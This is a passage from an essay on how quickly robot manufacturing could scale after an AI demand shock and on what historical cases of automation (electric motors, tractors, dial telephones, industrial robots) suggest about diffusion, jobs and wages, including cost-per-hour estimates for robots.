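| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
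|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers (thighs and other load-bearing joints) | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers (elbows) | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers (wrists and fingers) | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

The supply of reducers caps humanoid output at about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 level. The real limit is lower because other industries and quadruped robots also need reducers. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far more plentiful.

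Manufacturers can make more reducers without the clean rooms that chip factories need. Existing expansion plans suggest that output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year.

Those numbers are for robots with simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators, or motorised joints, in each hand, and a design like that could triple the number of reducers per robot. Today's supply would then be enough for fewer than 170,000 humanoids a year. Early buyers may not need such hands, because warehouse work and light manufacturing require less dexterity and better software can make up for a clumsy gripper.

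### Output three years after a shock

Denain and Rivière combine these limits to project yearly robot production rates at the end of 2030, three years after the assumed shock.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if nearly everything goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
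| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid projections are lower than the 10–30 million that wartime growth rates would imply because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed production. Drone production can start sooner because small workshops can assemble drones.

Even the lowest humanoid projection is above most forecasts that assume no shock. Bank of America forecast 1.2 million for 2030, and TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000. Such forecasts have a mixed record even over a single year. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected China to sell about 28,000 humanoids in 2026. Chinese companies had passed that number by the end of September, according to Counterpoint. Bank of America forecast 90,000 for the same year, and reaching that would require more than 50,000 shipments in the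 last quarter.

A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects a slower expansion, taking 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot that matches human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired ones. The participant compares this to Waymo's driverless taxis, which basically work but still need years of factory building and regulatory approval. If humanoid output reached 5–10 million a year in 2030 and then doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million six or seven years after the shock. The two timelines for the first 100 million are therefore only a few years apart, and slow regulators could account for the difference.

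### *AI 2027* and converted car factories

*AI 2027* expects much faster production. In its race ending, production reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028, a rate of 12 million a year. That is above the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids, and it comes two years earlier. Both accounts have the expansion beginning around the end of 2027, so in *AI 2027* production takes about one year to exceed the level Denain and Rivière expect after three.

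The two figures count different things, since the million a month in the slowdown ending includes vehicles and factory equipment. *AI 2027* describes many of these machines as stationary and similar to new machine tools, so a shortage of reducers for humanoid legs would not stop their production. The world already makes nearly three million wheeled robots a month if vacuum cleaners are included, so the scenario's figure is remarkable only because its robots can do factory or construction work.

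*AI 2027* bases its pace of robot production on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. AI would convert existing plants to make the first robots. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives the best-known wartime example. The American government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, and three years later the factory was producing a bomber an hour. The scenario supposes that superintelligence could make a similar change in one year. The co-author is sceptical of this, but can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

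The slowdown ending estimates robot output from US car production, which is about a million cars a month. Converting a tenth of the country's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, or one robot for each car those factories used to build. The scenario doesn't explain how output then rises to a million a month by mid-2028, but an essay that the co-author recommends for the calculation suggests one possible explanation.

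Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, compares cars and robots by weight. A car weighs about 1,500 kg and a humanoid about 80 kg. If a converted car factory kept half its capacity by weight, it could make about nine robots in place of each car. A tenth of America's car factories would then make about 940,000 robots a month, close to the scenario's million. By the same method, Todd estimates that all the world's car factories could reach nearly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years.

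Estimating by floor space gives a very different answer. Denain and Rivière expect a robot factory to make about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. On that basis, making a million robots a month would take the whole American car industry, and all the world's car factories would make about 80 million robots a year. Floor space is probably the better guide, because a product's assembly time depends more on its number of parts and joints than on its weight. But the estimate relies on RoboFab's unproven target, and AI might design robots that are much easier to assemble.

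In a discussion of Todd's essay *How quickly could robots scale up* on the forum LessWrong, one reader made the same point about parts, and others raised concerns about the supply of materials. One suggested that making a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's present lithium production. Using wartime aircraft production as a model, a reader guessed that output might grow tenfold every year for five years, but Todd replied that even wartime factories had not kept up that pace. If robot production grew as fast as synthetic rubber production did, the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table, it would take seven and a half years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

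Another reader thought Todd had underestimated repairs. A car that ran 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and wear out several engines and transmissions. By that comparison, a robot's yearly repairs might cost 220% of its purchase price, while Todd assumes 33%. A $10,000 robot would then cost about $3 an hour in hardware and repairs, still far below wages in rich countries. But each robot's repairs would use parts and labour worth two new robots a year, which would slow the growth in the number of robots.

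The timing in *AI 2027* is even harder to defend than its factory capacity. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full American conversion would take 6 to 10 months. The slowdown ending allows about five, from February to mid-2028, including the rise from 100,000 robots a month to a million. If all 12 million robots a year were humanoids, they would need 24 times the present output of planetary reducers. *AI 2027* concedes that no historical conversion has been as fast, but argues that superintelligences would direct the workers and track every part at every supplier.

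Such management could prevent many of the mistakes and waits that delay a normal factory. It would do less to shorten the time needed to make and install the machines that cut reducers, unless AI also found a way to do without them. Denain and Rivière leave out superintelligent managers and robots that build robots. They expect robots that build robots to shorten their timelines, but only after the first few waves of production. Their projections are therefore a reasonable guide to the first two or three years under human management, but they cannot rule out the scenario's pace.

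HumanoidMegaHub reports that Tesla is already converting a former car plant in Fremont, California, to make its Optimus robots, with deliveries due in 2027. The plant should provide better evidence than RoboFab of how many robots a factory can make per square foot.

### How the wider economy would respond

Counting robots and parts leaves out everyone else who wants the same steel, machine tools and builders. Binder models this competition by asking what would happen if AI able to do all human work arrived today. In the simplest version, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the existing economy invests in a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Let K be the automated sector's capital, g its growth rate when it reinvests everything, Y the yearly output of the existing economy, and f the fraction of Y that goes into the new sector. Then capital grows each year by:

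gK + fY

At first K is close to zero, so nearly all the growth comes from outside investment. Later the first term takes over, and the sector grows at the rate g whatever the value of f. Starting from nothing, its capital after t years is:

K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose g is 0.7, about one doubling a year, and the automated sector needs $1.25 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. If investors put in 10% of the existing economy's output each year, the new sector's output matches the existing economy's in 3.3 years. With 20% it takes 2.4 years, and with 5% it takes 4.2. Doubling the investment saves slightly less than a year, so even a huge financial boom could not bring the date forward much.

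This version is too optimistic in one way, because it assumes that any product can become capital, even though an economy cannot turn restaurant meals into machine tools. Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries, with a hypothetical planner splitting each industry's output between consumption and new capacity.

Binder finds that the boom in this model begins with shortages. Investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods rise in the short run. Higher prices bring idle factories back into use. Electricity generation grows slowly at first, doubling in about four years and again in another two, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

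Denain and Rivière's projections would imply a similar result. If humanoid output reached 5–10 million a year after three years, one or two more doublings would bring it to tens of millions. The agreement is useful because the methods differ, but both omit important constraints. Denain and Rivière do not model the competition for steel and builders. Binder's 71 industries are too broad to reveal a shortage of reducers, because reducer manufacturers are a tiny part of the industry that includes them.

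Binder's starting point is also further away than Denain and Rivière's. They assume only robots that can do most manual work, while Binder assumes AI that can do every job, including running the factories. The humanoid robots of late 2026 don't meet either assumption.

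## What the history of automation shows about speed

Once manufacturers can build capable robots, firms still have to put them to work. Economists call the spread of a technology from its first working use to general use diffusion. Its speed can differ greatly from the speed at which people recover after machines replace them. When an American city switched to dial telephones in the 1920s or 1930s, most of its operators' jobs disappeared almost at once. Ten years later, the women who had held those jobs were still more likely than similar women to have lower-paid work or none, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found in *Answering the Call of Automation*.

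### Electric motors and tractors

Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors supplied less than 5%, although factories had begun using them in the mid-1880s. Atack and Bateman's horsepower figures in *Power in manufacturing* imply that the motors' share reached 12% in 1904, 25% in 1909 and just under 39% in 1914. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports a share of just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

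Higher productivity took even longer to arrive than the motors did. For about thirty years before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour it used. During the 1920s the gap was more than 5% a year, and 13 of 14 major groups of industries sped up. Paul David had made this delay famous among economists before working on it with Wright. His *Computer and Dynamo* compares the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current, to explain why rapid innovation in computing had done so little for measured productivity. Homes were slow to change too. In 1900, about twenty years after the light bulb was invented, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

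Tractors took longer to spread than motors, but how much longer depends on the measure. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) gives both the share of American farms that had a tractor and tractors' share of the pulling power on farms, with horses and mules supplying the rest.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Tractors' share of farm pulling power | Farms with a tractor |
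|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1900 | 5% | – | – |
| 1909–10 | 25% | – | – |
| 1919–20 | Just over 50% | 11% | 4% |
| 1929–30 | 78% | 40% | 14% |
| 1940 | – | 65% | 23% |
| 1950 | – | 88% | 47% |
| 1959–60 | – | 97% | 72% |

Large farms bought tractors first. In 1940 fewer than a quarter of farms had one, but tractors already supplied almost two-thirds of the pulling power.

New investment shifted to tractors even sooner. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15–30% of the pulling power that farmers added each year, except in the worst years of the Depression. Horse breeders expected the decline, and by about 1930 they were raising only half the colts needed to maintain the number of working animals. Only 7% of farms had a tractor in 1925, so someone who looked only at that share would have missed that the change was well under way. For the same reason, the share of new equipment spending that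 goes to robots would give an earlier signal than the share of firms that own one.

### What held the machines back

Much of the delay came from old equipment that still worked. Suppose an industry's capacity grows by 3% a year, 5% of its old machines wear out each year, and every buyer switches to the new kind of machine today. The old machines would still provide half the capacity after almost nine years and a tenth of it after 28. A new kind of machine can therefore take a generation to spread even if every buyer chooses it immediately. If capacity doubled every year instead, the old machines' share would fall to a tenth in about three years. Old equipment would therefore soon make up little of the capacity of a robot economy that was already growing fast, but this wouldn't help the economy start growing that fast.

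American manufacturers hesitated to rebuild their factories around electric power because it did not pay to scrap serviceable plants designed for steam or water power. David and Wright describe how many firms added motors to their existing plants instead. In this "group drive" arrangement, a motor turned a long shaft, and belts from the shaft drove a group of machines. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. Without the shafts, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings with machines placed in the order of the work. Materials moved through them faster, and managers could rearrange one department without stopping the others.

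This redesign took decades to become common, but it then raised the output of each unit of capital. The capital needed per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in most of them during the previous two decades. In the growth formula used for the robot economy, this raises Y/K, which shortens the doubling time. Reorganising factories around robots could likewise slow the first years of growth and speed up the later ones.

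Replacing people in a single task can also require changes throughout a business. AT&T, the main American telephone company, took nearly a century to automate the connecting of calls. Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that the operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did, so AT&T first had to adapt its business and the new switches to each other. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets until the technology improved or the markets grew. Local managers' choices added to the delay. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until 1939.

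New machines also need people who know how to use them, sell them and fit them into existing work. Apart from Ford, the companies that succeeded in making tractors had started out making farm equipment. Olmstead and Rhode infer that it was easier for these companies to learn to build engines than for car manufacturers to learn to serve farmers. Farmers also changed their businesses. In 1916, about a third of the Illinois owners who found their tractor profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average. Many owners also ploughed their neighbours' land for a fee, which let small farms use a tractor without buying one. Robot owners could rent out their machines in the same way.

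### Friction or price

Early tractors were also poor substitutes for horses. They could plough, but they couldn't work between rows of growing crops until a new design appeared in 1924. Better air filters, rubber tyres and hydraulic hitches came later. Economists disagree about whether farmers were slow to buy tractors or sensibly waited for better ones, and the answer affects how fast we should expect robots to spread. A robot that clearly beat a worker on cost could spread fast if price and quality cause most delays, but even a very cheap robot might spread slowly if the main causes are habit and poor organisation.

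In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri argue that price and quality were enough to explain how quickly tractors spread. In their model, farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land each year, and can rent everything without difficulty. They fed in the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, along with an estimate that the average tractor's quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. The model closely reproduced the growth in the number of tractors.

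Wages matter in this model because horses need more human labour than tractors do. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled during the 1940s, when tractors spread fastest. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. The shortfall is much larger if tractor quality is held at its 1910 level instead.

The model's close fit is less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some settings to match the data for 1910 and 1960 and adjusted farm productivity so that total output matched the data. They also averaged prices over five years, which they acknowledge partly stands in for the adjustment costs that the model leaves out. After 1940, the number of horses falls much faster in the model than it did in reality. The results show that slow diffusion doesn't prove that farmers made mistakes,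 but they do not rule out other causes of delay.

Olmstead and Rhode also point to the price of horses, which fell by more than half in real terms between 1915 and 1925 as tractors reduced demand. Feed became cheaper too, so horses stayed competitive with tractors for longer. In the group of southern states that includes Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved in five years because farms and cities elsewhere needed fewer animals. Some Californian dealers took horses in part-exchange and shipped them to the South. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, however, horse prices hardly affected the number of tractors, because the animal itself was a small part of the cost of working with horses.

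Evidence from other industries also supports price as an explanation for how fast technologies spread. In *Technology Diffusion*, Stokey (2018) reviews 12 industrial innovations and finds that, after allowing for differences between industries, profitability and the size of the initial investment explain very well how fast each one spread.

Economists often summarise such speeds by the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. The share of users usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end:

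share = 1/(1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here m is the date when half the eventual users have adopted the technology, and b measures the speed of adoption. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/b years. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 21 innovations that found an average of 15 years, and another of 265 innovations in which most took between 15 and 30. Steam locomotives took 54 years, while hybrid corn took between 4 and 12. Farmers only had to buy different seed to switch to hybrid corn, whereas railways had to buy locomotives.

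### How long technologies take to reach other countries

These times describe how a technology spreads after it has arrived. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates an average lag of 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. A newer World Intellectual Property Organization paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), estimates 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. It infers each lag from the shape of a country's usage curve, since growth in use tends to slow the longer a technology has been in a country.

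| Technology | Starting date | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lags have clearly become shorter, but the table exaggerates the change. For solar power, the count starts with a laboratory cell at Bell Labs, while for 4G it starts with a commercial launch, after years of development. The mobile network figures also count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. The summary of results gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented since 2000, but the only two in the data are 3G and 4G, with average lags of seven and two years. Only 57% of the individual estimates were plausible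 and precise enough to use.

Most of the short lags were for digital technologies. Solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars took decades to arrive during the same period, because they depended on new factories, falling costs and often government support. A robot economy's software could reach another country in a day, but its machines would have to be built there or imported.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the countries that use one technology most tend to use the others most as well. Lagging countries have caught up three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones.

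### How long people took to recover

British workers in the early Industrial Revolution are the usual example of a slow recovery. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) compares output per worker with real wages, which are adjusted for the cost of living. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. On these figures, workers waited about two generations for their pay to catch up.

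Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New machinery made investment more profitable, so a larger share of income went to the owners of capital, who saved much of it. Once they had built up enough factories and equipment, wages rose along with productivity. That recovery depended on the new capital requiring workers, and robots might not require them.

Other historians dispute both the size of the pause and its cause. Gregory Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, used building workers' pay and found faster real wage growth before 1850. Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that wages bought little more than before but finds that the labour share hardly changed. He explains that the goods workers bought became more expensive relative to those they produced, so employers' costs rose roughly in line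 with productivity while workers gained little. In this account, wages grew slowly because technology was improving slowly, and the period is a poor example of machines taking income from labour.

The switch to dial telephones provides much clearer evidence, because it removed one well-defined job from one city at a time. Connecting telephone calls was one of the most common jobs for American women in 1920, and AT&T was the country's largest employer. By 1940, dial service covered over half of its network. Feigenbaum and Gross used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the switch in each city. They then used census records to compare young women's jobs before and after the switch in cities of up to 100,000 people. Of these cities, 261 had switched by 1940 and more than 2,500 had not.

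The number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50–80% as soon as a city switched. About 2% of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women disappeared, and because turnover was high, many more women would have held one of these jobs at some point. Yet later groups of young women were just as likely to be employed as earlier ones. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid work such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages had to fall for these women to find other work. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests that firms found new work for the women who were now available.

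The existing operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to link the operators' census records across marriages and name changes. They compared each operator with women of the same age, background and neighbourhood. After ten years, operators whose city had switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Older operators were especially likely to leave the workforce. Many younger women would have stopped working within ten years anyway, so the average loss understates the harm to those who had wanted a career.

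Of 78 displaced operators surveyed by the US Women's Bureau, 18 were back at the telephone company a year later and 33 had found work elsewhere, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

The recovery also depended on the rest of the economy. New jobs offset the losses less well in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing and in places where the Depression had weakened demand. Even a sudden loss of jobs may do little lasting harm to new workers if other employers are growing, but automation that hit most employers at once would remove that protection.

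Farm workers displaced by machines often recovered by leaving the farm. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the labour of about 1.7 million workers, which accounts for 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Farm wages doubled during the 1940s, so better jobs elsewhere were probably drawing workers away too. The change could be very fast within a region. Heinicke and Grove report in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* that the mechanical cotton picker spread between 1949 and 1964, and that most of the South's rural workforce had gone by 1970. Many of those who left the cotton fields were African Americans.

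### Industrial robots and local jobs

Factory robots have been common long enough for researchers to measure their effect on employment directly. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it had at the start and how quickly European firms in those industries had adopted robots, so a carmaking area, for example, was highly exposed. They used this estimate instead of comparing places with many and few robots because a factory might buy robots for the same reason it was cutting jobs.

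In an area that gained one more robot per 1,000 workers, the share of people with a job fell by about 0.4 percentage points relative to other areas, and wages fell by about 0.8%. Some of the benefit, such as cheaper goods, went to people elsewhere. Allowing for that, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the share of people with a job fell by 0.2 percentage points nationally and wages fell by 0.42%. The United States added about one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007, so the total effect was small.

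Germany had many more robots per worker but a milder result. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner, 2021) used a similar method for 1994 to 2014 and found no effect on total local employment. Manufacturing lost jobs, but business services gained about as many. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employer, often in a different occupation, and the manufacturing losses came entirely from hiring fewer young people. This is the reverse of the telephone case, in which young women found other work and existing operators lost out. Who loses out therefore seems to depend on whether employers retrain their staff or dismiss them. The labour share of income still fell in the German areas most exposed to robots.

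*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour worked. They did not significantly reduce total employment, though the share of hours worked by low-skilled people fell. This doesn't contradict the American finding, because comparing industries across countries is a less direct way to find local job losses than comparing towns.

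None of these estimates can be extrapolated to the AI scenarios. In Dean's story, the United States has 40 million robots in 2032, or about 250 for every 1,000 people now in work. Multiplying the American estimate by 250 gives a fall of 50 percentage points in the employed share of the population, five times the drop in the story. The robots in the studies were also mostly fixed arms that repeated programmed motions, while those in the scenarios could do many of the jobs that displaced factory workers moved into.

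### Whether these delays apply to AI workers

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Binder thinks this kind of delay would be short, because AI that could do any job would enter the economy more like skilled workers than like cars or trains. A firm that hires an engineer doesn't have to rebuild its offices first. The comparison applies better to some causes of delay than to others.

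The argument is most convincing for redesign. AT&T's switches could connect calls but could not do the other things the business relied on operators for, so the company had to reorganize around the switches. An AI that could handle the whole job would need much less preparation. But a robot at a human workstation resembles the electric motors that factories attached to their old shafts. Binder expects the workstations to change too, with tools mounted directly on robotic arms. If those factories are a guide, firms could adopt such robots quickly but wait years for the largest gains.

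Old equipment is also less of an obstacle when robots replace workers, because a firm does not own its workers and has no purchase to write off, as a manufacturer replacing a steam engine did. But people, like horses, can become cheaper when machines compete with them. If displaced workers accepted lower pay, some firms would employ them instead of buying robots, especially where wages were already low. Minimum wages and unemployment benefits would limit how far pay could fall and so might speed up automation.

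Training would be quicker as well, because a company can copy one trained AI as often as it likes, while every human recruit has to learn the job. Trusting AI with open-ended work may take longer. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A manager can test whether a robot has drilled a hole in the right place, but may want years of experience with AI before letting it run the factory. This need for experience is the strongest reason to expect delay even with very capable AI, and better models alone might not remove it.

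Binder's comparison also assumes an AI that can already do every job. Today's humanoids are more like early tractors, since they can do some tasks but firms still need people for the rest. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor still kept horses or mules. While robots remain at that stage, the older pattern of gradual improvement and mixed use is the better guide.

Current data fit both views. A quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Use at work is rising only gradually. Binder points out that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. But trying a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a company around AI, and the survey counts firms that do either as AI users.

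If every business eventually uses AI and adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, taking 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90%, then going from a quarter to 90% will take another 11 to 23 years. At the speed of hybrid corn, it would take three to nine. These figures are only a rough guide, because the share of users can differ greatly from the share of work done with the technology. Tractors did most of the pulling when under a quarter of farms had one, whereas a business can count as an AI user while people still do nearly all its work. The survey also provides little information about robots.

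Binder argues that even a slow start would only delay the industrial explosion, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for the world as a whole, but the difference between rival countries' delays matters a great deal. If output doubles annually, a two-year head start is enough for a fourfold lead. A gap of that size could come from factory permits, labour laws or managers' caution.

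Faster diffusion would also make recovery harder. In the past, much of the adjustment came from young people choosing different work, which spreads the change over a career of about forty years. If robots took over most physical work within five or ten years, most of the people affected would be adults already trained for something else, like the telephone operators who were already in the job when it was automated. Young people might do no better, because typing and secretarial work could absorb earlier young workers only while people did it more cheaply than machines.

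Horses did not recover. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to about 3 million in 1960. Binder recalls that Leontief, who developed input-output tables, expected human workers to be replaced in the same way. But horses were used for little besides pulling and carrying, and engines took over both. People can do thousands of jobs, so the comparison holds only if machines can do nearly all of them at a lower cost.

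## What happens to jobs and wages as robots multiply

Whether machines would replace human workers as they replaced horses depends partly on what the machines can do, how much an hour of their work costs and when they arrive. A company can copy a trained AI in minutes, but building large numbers of robots requires factories and takes years. AI may therefore be able to do most office work while there are still few robots. People who work with their hands would then be in short supply, and their pay could rise until robots became plentiful, when it could fall again.

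### People working under AI direction

Forethought expects the first period to be one of "AI-directed human labour", because this requires better AI but not better robots. Manual workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. AI would watch what they did, advise them in real time and coordinate the crews on large projects. It could also use the recordings to find better ways of running whole factories. Many office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would move into manual work.

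Forethought estimates the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so AI direction might double what a typical worker produces. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and AI management might bring the rest up to their level. The number of manual workers might also double. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. Further growth would need robots, because people can only work so efficiently.

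A tenfold gain is probably too high. The best firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two factors counts some of the same advantage twice. Extra workers also need machines and materials. Binder's figures suggest that running American plants around the clock would raise the output of existing equipment by very roughly 40%. A tenfold increase would also require getting much more out of each machine or building many more machines.

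Binder and *AI 2027* both describe factories or building sites hiring more people at first, because people are needed to build the first robots and the plants that make them. In *AI 2027*, the special economic zones pay displaced workers partly in company shares. The shares could matter more than the high salaries in the long run, since they could provide an income after robots take over the work.

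### The years to 2030 with AI but few robots

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a period much like this one. The working paper, from an institute that belongs to the AI developer Anthropic, follows the American economy to the start of 2030 in three scenarios and gives no probabilities for them. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work and robots do not improve, so the results are a guide only to the years before robots become plentiful.

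In the model, about 62% of workers are in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The other 38% include builders, drivers, factory workers and cooks. In the extreme scenario, AI can do or help with 50% of tasks and people use it for those tasks 60% of the time, so AI plays a part in 30% of all work, or about half of cognitive work. When AI does a task alone, the pay for that task goes to the owners of the equipment. Workers whom firms no longer need have to look for other jobs, often in unfamiliar occupations.

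| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
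| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Wages outside the cognitive group rise because cognitive work and other work complement each other. If architects' plans become cheaper, customers may order more buildings, and each building still needs builders. In the extreme scenario, workers outside the cognitive group earn a third more than they would without AI. Workers as a whole gain almost nothing, because the labour share falls by a quarter while the economy becomes a third larger. Capital owners' income is 81% higher.

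Far fewer people switch to manual work here than Forethought imagines. Doubling the non-cognitive workforce would require about 60% of all cognitive workers to switch. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5%, but the paper's figures imply that non-cognitive employment grows by only about 13%. For every eight cognitive jobs lost, about three people find non-cognitive work and five become unemployed. This is partly because the paper assumes that searching for a job outside one's own group is only 4% as effective as searching within it, compared with 17% in normal times. AI that could guide a beginner through a new job might make switching much easier, as Forethought expects.

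Cognitive workers can lose out through lower pay or unemployment, depending on how fast wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI, but only 2.6% would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, 24% would be unemployed, and those still working would earn 3% more.

Some of the paper's simplifications make the results too favourable to workers. It leaves out the feedback loop in which people who lose their jobs spend less, which leads firms to cut more jobs. It also assumes that anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the full going wage. But the extreme scenario also makes a harsh assumption, that AI creates no new tasks for people. New tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, and there were about half as many new tasks as automated ones from 1987 to 2017.

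The average wage for manual work may also hide a difference between skilled tradespeople and beginners. Korinek and colleagues cite a model by Autor and Thompson in which a job's pay falls when machines take over its expert tasks and rises when they take over its simple ones. An AI that tells a beginner how to wire a house takes over an expert task. Electricians might therefore gain less from the boom than unskilled labourers, even though both would be in demand.

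Wages in the model also depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI if capital is slow to expand, and 30% higher if investors can add as much as they want at an unchanged return. Robot factories would make it much easier to add capital, which would help workers in this model, but only because physical tasks still need people.

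### What an hour of robot work would cost

Once robots can do physical tasks too, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than a robot would cost for the same work. The hourly cost of a robot therefore sets a ceiling on wages for any task it can do:

hourly cost = (Pr/(1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) + U)/(eH)

Here P is the robot's price, n its life in years, U its yearly upkeep, H the hours it works in a year, e its hourly output compared with a person's, and r the interest rate. The first term is the yearly payment on a loan that the owner repays over the robot's life.

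Binder's $30,000 robot would cost about $2.36 an hour if it lasted five years and worked as well as a person for 20 hours a day, or 7,300 hours a year. That is less than a fifth of what the lowest-paid American labourers in Forethought's range earn. A five-year loan to buy the robot would cost about $7,200 a year at 6.5% interest, the return on capital that Korinek and colleagues use for an economy without AI. Upkeep would add $10,000 a year, a third of the robot's price, which is the share Todd assumes, bringing the total to $17,200 a year.

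The result depends strongly on the assumptions. Each row below changes only what it names, except the last.

| Change to the example | Cost of an hour of human-equivalent work |
|---|---|
| None | $2.40 |
| Robot does half as much per hour as a person | $4.70 |
| Robot works 40 hours a week, with the same upkeep per hour | $4.80 |
| Robot costs $100,000, with upkeep still a third of its price | $7.90 |
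| Upkeep costs 220% of the price each year | $10 |
| $100,000 robot, half as productive, with 220% upkeep | $67 |

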